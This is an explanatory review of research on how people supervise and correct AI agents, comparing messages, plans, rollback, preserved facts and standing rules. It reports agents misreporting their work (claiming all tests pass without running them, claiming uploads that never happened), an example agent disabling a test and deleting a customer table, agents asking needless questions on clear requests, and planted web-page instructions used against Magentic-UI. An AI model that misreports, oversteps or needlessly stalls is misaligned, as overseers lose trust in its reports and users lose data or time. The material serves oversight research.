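Needless questions can be a serious fault in small models. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, gave agents requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" when there was exactly one such draft. Four of the five models asked needless questions, such as which draft the user meant, on more than 80% of clear requests. The researchers had picked models with this fault, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general. In four of the five, the model's internal activity correctly indicated that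 the request was clear, but the model asked anyway. A prompt instruction intended to help increased the supervisor's simulated workload. Adjusting the model's internal activity at the moment of decision removed most of that workload.

### Three annotators and one run

Records of interventions show when one person stepped in, but not whether someone else watching the same run would have done so. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested this on a run of 56 actions in which a Claude agent fixed a bug in an astronomy library after a long struggle. Three annotators, working separately from the same written instructions, marked every action where the agent should pause, reflect on its approach or clarify something it didn't understand. They were instructed to treat intervention as the exception.

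The annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. All three never flagged the same action, and two of them coincided on six actions. If each had scattered the same number of flags at random, they would have coincided on four or five. Modgil summarised this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

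Two annotators labelled an action differently 27.38% of the time, compared with 28.74% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore 1 − 0.2738 ÷ 0.2874, or 0.047. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions from such labels. The annotators also disagreed about which kind of intervention was needed.

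The sample is tiny, with one run, three annotators and 29 flags, so replacing one annotator could change the result completely. Two of the three agreed fairly well, sharing three flags when chance would give about one. Modgil discarded the third annotator's first attempt, which flagged 53 of the 56 actions, and explained the task again. Alpha is also a strict measure, since it counts flags on actions 42 and 43 as a full disagreement even though the difference would barely affect an agent.

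Modgil compared automatic detectors with one annotator's flags. GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model, never called for an intervention, even when it received the whole run so far. Larger models did, but inconsistently. Claude called for reflection 6 times in one test and 13 times in another with identical settings.

Another detector failed in the opposite way. It used a program that models emotions to estimate how frustrated a human developer would be after each of the agent's actions, and called for an intervention whenever frustration or a related score passed a fixed threshold. Over five runs, its triggers fired on 39% to 83% of actions, because the frustration score soon reached its maximum and stayed there. Modgil originally blamed the agents for supposedly showing no sign of recovering from setbacks.

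An erratum in the second version withdraws that explanation, because the constant firing came from the instrument. The frustration score was supposed to fade with time, but the replay set the time between actions to zero, so it never did. The program also couldn't register a recovery, because none of its eight rules for reading the agent's behaviour could lower frustration, even though the agents used language suggesting recovery in 21 of 218 steps. The firing rates still stand, as do the annotators' results, which didn't involve the program.

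Modgil's follow-up, *Bistable by Construction* (2026), found that correcting the clock doesn't fix this kind of detector. If the score fades by the second, the detector fires constantly when an agent acts quickly and never when it acts slowly. Real agents acted about every 1.5 seconds, which is fast enough to keep it firing. A detector that responded only to sudden rises fired at most three times per run, which is tolerable, but nobody has shown that a sudden rise is a good time to step in.

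### One right moment or several

Modgil's annotators might have disagreed because no moment was right, or because several were acceptable. In the example run, a developer who watches closely could reasonably intervene at step 12, when the agent removes the code that reads the old settings files. Another might wait for the second failed test at step 21, and a third might wait until the agent marks the test as out of date at step 27. These choices would count as disagreement under alpha, although any of them would save the settings table. Intervening after step 31, when the agent deletes the table, would be too late.

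CowCorpus also suggests that the acceptable moment depends on the person, since people doing the same ten tasks differed in how early they stepped in and whether they handed control back. But people can agree closely when a request has one correct reading. In the study by Zavattari and colleagues, human annotators matched a fixed rule for intervening with a kappa, a measure similar to alpha, of 0.90 to 0.97. Their task, judging a single obvious fault in a workspace with three items, was much easier than judging a 56-action debugging session.

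It would probably be more useful to ask annotators for the latest step at which someone must intervene. People with different styles could agree on that deadline even if they would step in at different times before it. A system could then learn when each user tends to step in before the deadline, though learning this takes a lot of data. Huq and colleagues found that models trained on one style generally predicted that style best, but the takeover group had stepped in only 11 times, and a model trained on the hands-on group predicted that group better than its own model did.

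Another approach is to predict whether stepping in would help, rather than whether a person would do it. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to label actions in recorded coding runs as ones to allow, redirect or hold for a human, based partly on what happened next. People checked the labels and rejected a quarter of the proposed interventions. Small models trained on the remaining labels then judged actions before they ran, and raised coding agents' completion rates by up to 14% on a set of 50 tasks. The labels are still opinions formed in hindsight, because nobody reran each task from the same point with and without the intervention, as Li and colleagues did in their 82,000 continuations. On failed runs from another source, the trained models identified the exact decisive error only about 10% of the time.

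Zhao, Li and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,184 failed command-line runs, which suggests that imitating when people intervene is the wrong goal. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were typically unrecoverable by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came at around step 16. People mostly react to what they can see, so a system that perfectly predicted their interventions would step in too late in many of these runs. Predicting people makes more sense for preferences, such as the brand of toothpaste, where the user is the only authority.

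### Showing people the agent's work

Most harnesses show the user a trace, a running list of the agent's steps with its explanations and perhaps some screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using these traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf.

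In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the people noticed. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a pizza order and believed it, but the order contained only two.

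The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text cited evidence for its answer, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People also took longest with the specification. Their comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because they often accepted a wrong answer when the steps leading to it looked reasonable.

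The third study tested a new display that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve new people judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
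| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting two good answers. They found errors faster but didn't find more, and they became most overconfident when they were wrong. The study had so few people that the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly stronger. One likely cause of that confidence is that the new display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. People could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

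Except for the first, these studies looked at finished answers, and a person supervising a live run has less time. The list of assumptions still looks like the most promising part of the design. In the example, a line at step 12 saying "Assumed that 'keep support for the old settings files' means keeping the files themselves" would let the developer correct the misreading in seconds. A flowchart wouldn't reveal the misreading, because the upgrade steps would look sensible. But it is hard to get the agent to list that assumption, because it may not identify its reading as an assumption. The researchers wrote their annotations by hand, so they didn't test whether software could produce them.

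*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on web pages designed to manipulate their users. It found that people asked to confirm an action couldn't tell whether the agent had checked for manipulation. The paper recommends that confirmation requests show what the agent inspected.

### When the agent writes its own report

Many people skip the trace and read the agent's final message. In one session from *SWE-chat*, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the harness's record of tool calls, using the same collection of 5,851 sessions.

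The reports referred to 9.4% of the agents' actions on average. Some omission is unavoidable and even welcome, because the median session had 59 actions and developers don't want to read about every one. The median report made four claims. But the amount a report omitted was almost no help in predicting problems. Reports from sessions in which the developer later changed or removed the agent's code omitted only 1.6 percentage points more than the others.

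The researchers also looked at what happens when an agent departs from its plan. They reduced the plan, the actions and the report to sequences of six broad types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then measured how much of the report's sequence also appears, in the same order, in each of the other two:

drift = share of report found in the plan − share of report found in the actions

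A positive score means the report is closer to what the agent planned than to what it did. Scores were positive in 39% of sessions, and the median was zero, so reports don't generally favour the plan. But the score rose clearly as the work departed further from the plan (a correlation of 0.55). Reports tended to follow the actions when the agent kept to its plan and the abandoned plan when it didn't, so they are least faithful to the process when users most need an accurate account of it.

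These categories are too broad to detect many errors. If an agent edits the wrong file and reports editing the right one, both the actual edit and the reported one count as writing. The study also provides no reliable estimate of how often reports are false. A language model judged whether the record supported each claim, but it agreed with human judgement only 56% of the time and was too lenient, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from its verdicts. In one example they checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files, not run them. In another, the agent reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the record contained no upload.

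Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the display should link each claimed result to the action that verified it, and mark any result with no such action. That would expose both these claims. In the example run, though, the link would lead to a real test run that passed, so the display would also have to report that the agent had disabled a test since the previous test run.

The harness could also list irreversible actions itself, regardless of what the agent reports. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions in these sessions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, about one for every five sessions. A list that short would take almost no time to read, and an entry like "deleted a database table" would be hard to miss. The list belongs in the live display rather than the closing report.

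### Whether supervising agents wears people out

Better displays help only if the person supervising can use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people gradually lose that ability as they work with agents. To supervise well, a person needs to know the work, stay attentive and keep track of what the agent is doing. People maintain those abilities mainly by doing the work, which the agent now does for them. As the agent improves, its supervisor gets less practice, and the remaining failures are rare and difficult. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may make it worse by training models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the models will learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans.

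People certainly use agents a lot. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The evidence that this does harm is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Much of the remaining evidence they cite is about other activities, such as colonoscopies by doctors who had got used to AI assistance and essays written with a chatbot. They cite no measurement of whether people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of supervising one. Anthropic's testers did miss more planted commands as a session went on, but that points to tiredness, which may go away after a night's sleep, rather than lost skill.

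Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both problems. Some belong in the software and others in how an employer organises the work:

- Friction at important moments. The person might write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on.
- Fewer and better decisions. Fixed limits on what the agent may do alone, automatic checks and reviews of related changes in one batch would save attention for questions that need judgement.
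- Checks on the supervisor. Employers can plant known errors to see whether people catch them, or watch for approvals that get faster as the work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.
- Practice and training. People regularly do the underlying task without AI, and learn which errors to expect.
- Breaks, rotation and shifts, so that nobody supervises long runs alone.
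- Suitable roles. The reviewer should know the subject, shouldn't gain from approving the work, and shouldn't have output targets that punish careful reading.

Mitchell and colleagues draw these remedies from research on other kinds of automation and haven't tested the combination on people who supervise agents. Several of the remedies also take extra time, and they acknowledge that users tend to dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

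The best reply is that people adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Anthropic's usage data partly support this, since experienced users interrupt more often even as they approve less. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the person has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Neither side has decisive evidence, because a higher rate of interruption doesn't show that people are interrupting the right runs. Planting the same errors for new and experienced users, and repeating the test after several months, would show whether supervisors get better or worse at catching them.

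Another reply is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but think that tools can't make up for exhaustion or lack of expertise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support this, since people using a carefully designed display caught the same number of errors and had more misplaced confidence. The reply is stronger for automated reviewers, which don't get tired, but they still leave some decisions to people.

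Friction doesn't have to slow the agent down if it comes before the run. In the example, the developer could spend a minute writing down that, after the upgrade, the software must still read old settings files and every customer's saved settings must be intact. The developer could then check the agent's plan and list of assumptions against these requirements, instead of asking only whether the steps look reasonable.

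## What an intervention should change: message, action, plan, state or rule

A developer who notices the misreading at step 12 still has to choose what to change. They could explain the mistake in a message, refuse the agent's next command, rewrite its plan, or restore the missing code themselves. They could also return the project to an earlier state, list what the upgrade must not change, or write a rule against deleting customer data. Researchers and companies have built working systems around each of these options but disagree about which one a person should normally use.

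### Messages and single actions

The best argument for a message is that anyone can write one. It needs no special display, and it can include a reason as well as an instruction. In *Plover*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a system around an editable plan for agents that operate a computer through its screen. But when they repaired failed runs, a sentence or two of ordinary language resolved 11 of them, while marks on a screenshot and automatic replanning resolved nine each. A typical message was an instruction to use the supplier menu on the left instead of the archived list, and took less than 15 seconds to write.

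Language is less precise than pointing for showing an agent where to act on a screen. When a screen has several similar menus, describing the right one can also take longer than pointing to it. All six people in an early study of Plover found it more precise to mark a screenshot. The tests of mid-task messages also showed that agents often carry out only part of a correction.

Blocking a single action doesn't depend on the model, because the harness enforces the decision. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes such a guard for Microsoft's browser agent of the same name. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always needs approval to upload a file and never needs it to scroll. A click could be harmless or place an order, so a language model decides whether to ask the user.

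Refusing an action blocks exactly that action but doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI, apparently in the same sessions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used for their first study. Four of them wanted the approval prompt to let them change the plan as well as approve or refuse. Six thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart.

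### Plans that people can edit

A plan lets a person correct many actions at once, before any of them run. Plover divides it into two parts:

plan = (completed steps, pending steps)

In Plover, the person can edit a pending step, type a correction, or circle something on a screenshot. A planning model then proposes new pending steps, and the person compares them with the old ones before approving. Plover also proposes a repair without being asked if the agent keeps repeating actions and the screen barely changes. The completed steps stay fixed, so a small correction can't make the agent redo the whole job. But if a completed step was wrong, the person can only add a new step that repairs the damage.

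To test this, Venkatesan and colleagues ran an agent without help on 38 office and web tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. The agent did not fully complete 26 of them. They ran those 26 again, and this time the paper's first author stepped in when the agent went wrong, about twice per task. The result improved on 23 tasks, 17 of which the agent now fully completed.

Someone who helped build the system is about the best user it could have, and the researchers call the result an upper bound. The agent also completed 12 of the 38 supposedly failed tasks without help in the first run. It might have completed some of the other 26 on a second unaided attempt, but the researchers didn't try one. They also didn't intervene in the 12 successful runs, so the test can't show how often intervening disrupts a run that would have succeeded.

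Magentic-UI's users had less success with editing plans. Ten of the 12 changed a plan during a run, with mixed results, and three complained that the agent hadn't adopted their changes. Four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. In a separate test with a simulated user, the agent completed 52% of a set of GAIA questions, compared with 30% on its own. The simulated user was a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each task. It gave the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, so the gain is weak evidence of how much editing a plan helps.

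*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research assistant that lets people revise completed steps. They can edit a step's description or its result, for example by removing irrelevant papers from search results, and the agent reruns the later steps with the edited result. They can also assign a step to themselves.

Sixteen researchers each did one task from their own projects with Cocoa and another with a chat window that ran the same agent. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, and nobody rated chat higher. Ease of use did not clearly differ. With Cocoa they spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output, compared with 54% with chat, and 15% improving results or doing steps themselves, compared with 3%. They edited 28 of the 86 plan steps. These figures show that people felt more in control and were more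 active, but not that their research was better.

Rerunning a step is safe in Cocoa because a literature search changes nothing outside the document, but rerunning a step that sends an email would send the email again.

A plan also has to be detailed enough to show the mistake. On three of the four test sets, Magentic-UI's plans had a median of two steps, each covering many actions. A two-step plan for the database upgrade might read "Upgrade the library, then fix any failing tests", which wouldn't show the misreading. A plan with a line for each of the 60 steps might show it, but few people would read the whole plan.

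### Working on the same thing as the agent

Sometimes it is easier to make a change than to describe it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, using an agent in Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. In the first version, 10 designers could watch each of the agent's changes appear on the page. If they edited something while the agent was working, it sometimes misread or reversed the edit, and designers who experienced this avoided intervening again.

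The researchers then built Cleo, which separates the designer's changes from the agent's. After each round of actions, Cleo revises its plan only if the designer's edits conflict with it or suggest a new direction. Twelve professional designers used Cleo on two tasks, then watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. The table covers 255 turns, and a designer could do several of these things in one turn.

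| What the designer did | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70% |
| Left it alone and worked on something else | 69% |
| Joined in | 34% |
| Gave it new instructions | 27% |
| Stopped it | 7% |

Designers joined in the agent's work when showing the change was easier than explaining it and they had no other work to do. They gave instructions when words were enough and they expected the agent to understand. They stopped the agent when they didn't know how to help it or thought it couldn't do the job. A misunderstanding or a drop in quality could lead to any of these responses.

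Designers didn't always join in to correct the agent. Some finished one of its pending jobs to save time, or copied a half-finished design to develop separately. In about 4% of turns, the agent's unfinished work gave the designer a new idea. A system that treats every edit as a correction would handle these cases wrongly.

Son and colleagues had no comparison group and report no ratings of the finished designs, so their results show how people like to intervene rather than whether intervening helps. Each turn was also limited to ten rounds of action, whereas on a job of several hours the designer would have to be watching at the right moment. The person intervening also needs to be able to do the work. The developer in the example could restore the missing code in a minute, but a manager who had asked for the same upgrade probably couldn't.

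### Going back to a saved state

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state, and rolling back means returning to it. This can undo a series of mistakes at once, and the person intervening only needs to know when the run was last going well, not how to fix each mistake.

According to Anthropic's *file checkpointing* guide, Claude Code can back up files before changing them with its editing tools, and each request that starts a turn becomes a checkpoint. Anthropic warns that these checkpoints don't track changes made by shell commands, so restoring one may not undo those changes.

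In the example, the only checkpoint in the turn is the original request. If the developer rewinds at step 27, the code the agent removed at step 12 comes back, as long as the agent used an editing tool to remove it, but all the agent's good edits disappear too. If the developer rewinds after step 31, the settings table stays deleted because it is in the database.

Rewinding files this way also leaves the conversation as it was, so the model's context still describes edits that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can learn from them. But some of what an agent remembers may be false after a rollback. If the developer rolls back the upgrade, "the code that reads these files is missing" becomes false, though "the test loads an old settings file" is still true and useful. *Rollback the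 World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that keeps general lessons and resets its observations of the abandoned attempt.

Rollback works least well on anything outside the agent's own computer. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent makes a bank payment and the operator then rewinds the agent to an earlier checkpoint, which doesn't undo the payment. When the agent tries again, the model makes up a new reference number, so the bank accepts a second payment. ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible effects to prevent such repeats.

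Other systems try to reverse changes the agent has made outside itself. *Planarian* (2026) argues that a rollback has to keep local files, remote services and the agent's context consistent. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Planarian copies local state and records a compensating action for each remote change, then runs those actions to undo the changes during a rollback. What it can undo still depends on what the remote service allows. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers and finds that few can undo effects such as payments and deletions.

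Rolling back a run that was going well also wastes good work. The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* made agents perform worse partly by undoing their actions.

### Facts that the agent must preserve

People usually care more about an agent's result than its procedure. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of moving a project briefing back by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking has to stay as it is. A plan lists what the agent will do next, so it has no natural place for the flight booking, which no step involves.

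Their system, TaskVM, lets the user edit a table with three kinds of entry. Desired values are what the agent should bring about, preserved facts are what it must leave alone, and observed values are what the applications currently show. A task counts as finished only under this condition:

finished = observed values match the desired values, and the preserved facts are unchanged

A separate model call, without access to the agent's reasoning, judges this from new screenshots. If the user edits the table during a run, TaskVM discards any action the agent proposed under the old version but hasn't carried out. It also sorts the agent's past actions into three groups for recovery. It can reverse some, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form. It can compensate for others, such as sending a mistaken notice, by sending a cancellation. It marks the rest, such as a completed payment, as irreversible.

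Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with an ordinary agent on 36 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both. TaskVM met every requirement on 21 tasks and the ordinary agent on 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also built the tasks around the obligations TaskVM was designed to track. TaskVM took about nine minutes per task and the ordinary agent about four. TaskVM restored earlier values in four of six trials, while the ordinary agent did so in none of three.

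In a second test, 37 people supervised agents through both TaskVM and a chat window. They watched replays of recorded runs, so the agent behaved the same way in both. They rated their control over recovery at 5.6 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.6 with chat, and their trust at 5.5 and 4.4. Eleven used TaskVM's rollback at least once, and two did something similar with chat.

Their corrections were no better, though. The researchers scored each person's own intervention. With each interface, 12 of 35 were right at the first check and 18 of 35 by the end of the task. But by the end, 36 of the 37 people had succeeded with exactly one of the two interfaces, half of them with TaskVM and half with chat, which would be extremely unlikely if each person's two results were independent. Perhaps the rotation of tasks gave nearly everyone one easy correction and one hard one. If so, the equal totals are little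 evidence about either interface, and the study shows only that people felt more in control with TaskVM.

Screenshots also limit what TaskVM can check. A booking page may display a new date even though the airline has not processed the change. The verifier also runs on the same model as the agent, so it may make the same mistakes.

### Rules that stay in force

A standing rule is a decision that a person makes once and software then applies every time. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each one names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. One of their examples asks the user to confirm any bank transfer to someone outside the family. A similar rule for the database upgrade might look like this:

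```
rule @protect_customer_data
trigger  database_command
check    deletes_table
         holds_customer_data
enforce  user_inspection
end
```

The rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider. Checking rules adds only milliseconds, and a rule is kept outside the agent's context, so it doesn't fade over a long run. Writing the conditions is the difficult part. A programmer has to supply a short program that decides whether a table holds customer data, and the rule's accuracy depends on that program.

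Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested the rules on an agent that controls a robot. With the rules, the agent carried out no hazardous requests, compared with 0% to 79% without them, depending on the type of hazard. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, which implies a disruption rate of at least 7%, unless the drop was due to chance.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so they knew what to guard against. Rules that o1, an older OpenAI model, wrote from a few examples caught 71% of hazardous cases. In a separate test with risky programming requests, hand-written rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless on inspection.

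### The seven options compared

The table applies the same five tests to each option. The answers are based on how the systems work, because none of the studies compared all seven options on the same runs.

| What the person changes | Can it express the correction exactly? | When does it take effect? | Does it last through a long run? | Can it undo past actions? | What must the person understand first? |
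|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | It can express almost anything, but not always precisely | At the next model request | Only if it stays in the context and the model keeps following it | Only if the agent can do so when asked | What is wrong |
| Single action | Yes, but only for that action | Before the action runs | No | No | What the action would do |
| Plan | Yes, if the plan is detailed enough | When the agent reaches the changed step | Until somebody revises the plan | Only through an added repair step | The plan, and how much of it is done |
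| The work itself | Yes, for the part edited | At once | Only if the agent recognises the edit as deliberate | Yes, by hand | How to do the work |
| Saved state | No, it only returns to an earlier point | At once | No, the agent can repeat the mistake | Yes, for whatever the checkpoint covers | When the run was last sound |
| Preserved facts | Yes, if somebody can observe the fact | At the next check | Yes | Partly, where the actions are reversible | Which results matter |
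| Standing rule | Only for cases that fit its conditions | Before each matching action | Yes | No | What could go wrong |

Longer-lasting interventions require more foresight. A person can write a message without preparation after seeing something odd, but its effect may not last. A rule applies just as firmly at step 6,000 as at step 6, but somebody has to anticipate the problem. Preserved facts require less foresight than rules because the developer can write "customers' saved settings stay intact" without guessing how an agent might damage them, whereas a rule has to specify the dangerous command.

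### The three faults in the example run

A message is the natural choice for correcting the misreading at step 12 because it can explain what "support" means and ask the agent to restore the code. Editing the plan would also work if the plan is detailed enough. Restoring the code by hand fixes the immediate damage, but an agent that still misreads the request may remove the code again. Rolling back has the same weakness because the agent would start again from the same ambiguous request. Refusing the edit at step 12 would not tell the agent why it was refused.

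A list of preserved facts might not catch the misreading either. If software writes the list from the developer's request, it could turn "keep support for the old settings files" into "the old settings files stay unchanged". The agent does leave those files unchanged, so the check would pass.

The quickest remedy for the seven failed test runs from step 20 to step 26 is for a developer who realises that the test needs the missing code to put it back directly, after which the next run passes. Telling the agent what is missing works almost as well. A rule that limits repeated test runs would end the repetition without fixing the cause. Preserved facts don't help because the test runs damage nothing. The table would show only that the tests still weren't passing, which is equally true of an agent making steady progress.

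At step 31, the developer has to prevent the deletion. Blocking that one action is enough for the moment, and a rule can do that while the developer is asleep. A message may arrive too late or fail to persuade the agent. The developer can't restore the table afterwards, by hand or from a checkpoint, because there is no copy. Preserved facts identify exactly what matters, but TaskVM checks them against the screen after the agent has acted, so it would report that the settings were already gone.

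No single option can therefore handle all three faults. A message can express more of the needed corrections than the other options, but it can't reliably prevent the deletion, which is the worst fault of the run. The rule prevents the deletion but leaves the developer with an upgrade that can't read the old files.

### One common object or several layers

Yang and colleagues argue that interventions should focus on the facts the agent should make true and those it should preserve. The agent can then freely revise its plan, which is one way of satisfying them. Venkatesan and colleagues also favour having every intervention change the same object, but they choose the plan. In Plover, a typed message, a mark on a screenshot and an automatic repair all change the same list of pending steps.

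In both designs, people only have to learn one display and can find every correction in one place. A shared object also prevents contradictions. If an agent follows a plan while the developer edits files that the plan is about to change, one of them will undo the other's work, as happened to the first group of designers in Figma.

One objection is that no single object represents every kind of work well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their facts suit office tasks better than video editing or drawing, where it is hard to list in advance what should stay the same. Designers often discovered what they wanted only when they saw the agent's half-finished work. A common object can also slow down simple corrections. Someone who wants a heading slightly further left would rather move it than edit a table of desired values.

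One reason to intervene at several layers is that faults differ in kind and timing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that enforcement constrains an action before it happens, while rollback and compensation deal with its effects afterwards. A system with only one of these can't handle faults that need the other. Venkatesan and colleagues also conclude that no single form of repair suits every failure, even though they built their system around the plan.

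Magentic-UI lets the user edit its plan, approve single actions and take over its browser, and it runs code in a sealed-off environment. Its developers tried 24 attacks on it, such as web pages with planted instructions, and none succeeded with the normal protections in place. When they switched the protections off, some of the planted instructions worked. The developers chose the attacks, so others might still get through, but the result supports having a second protection in case a person or a model misses something at the first.

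Layers can also interfere with each other. Three Magentic-UI users were annoyed at having to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. Plover lets a person take over the mouse and keyboard but doesn't add their actions to the plan. More layers also mean more to learn, and a user in a hurry may choose a weak one, typing "don't delete anything" when a rule would have been safer.

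The two positions are easier to reconcile if a person's instruction can take a different form from the changes the harness makes. The developer could type one sentence: "The software must still read the old settings files, and customers' saved settings must survive." The harness could then add two preserved facts, insert a plan step to restore the missing code, and block any command that deletes the settings table. If these later conflicted, the block would override the plan. The person would have one familiar way to correct the agent, and the harness would still apply a suitable control to each fault.

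This adds a translation step, which can go wrong in the same way as the original request. A model that misreads "support" could write the misreading into the facts, the plan and the rule at once, and the error would then be harder to correct than a bad line in the conversation. Plover displays a short summary of the constraints it has inferred from the user's corrections, and the user approves each proposed change to the plan. The harness should require the same approval for a rule that can block actions for the rest of a run, and it should show both the rule's wording and its effect on the next few commands.
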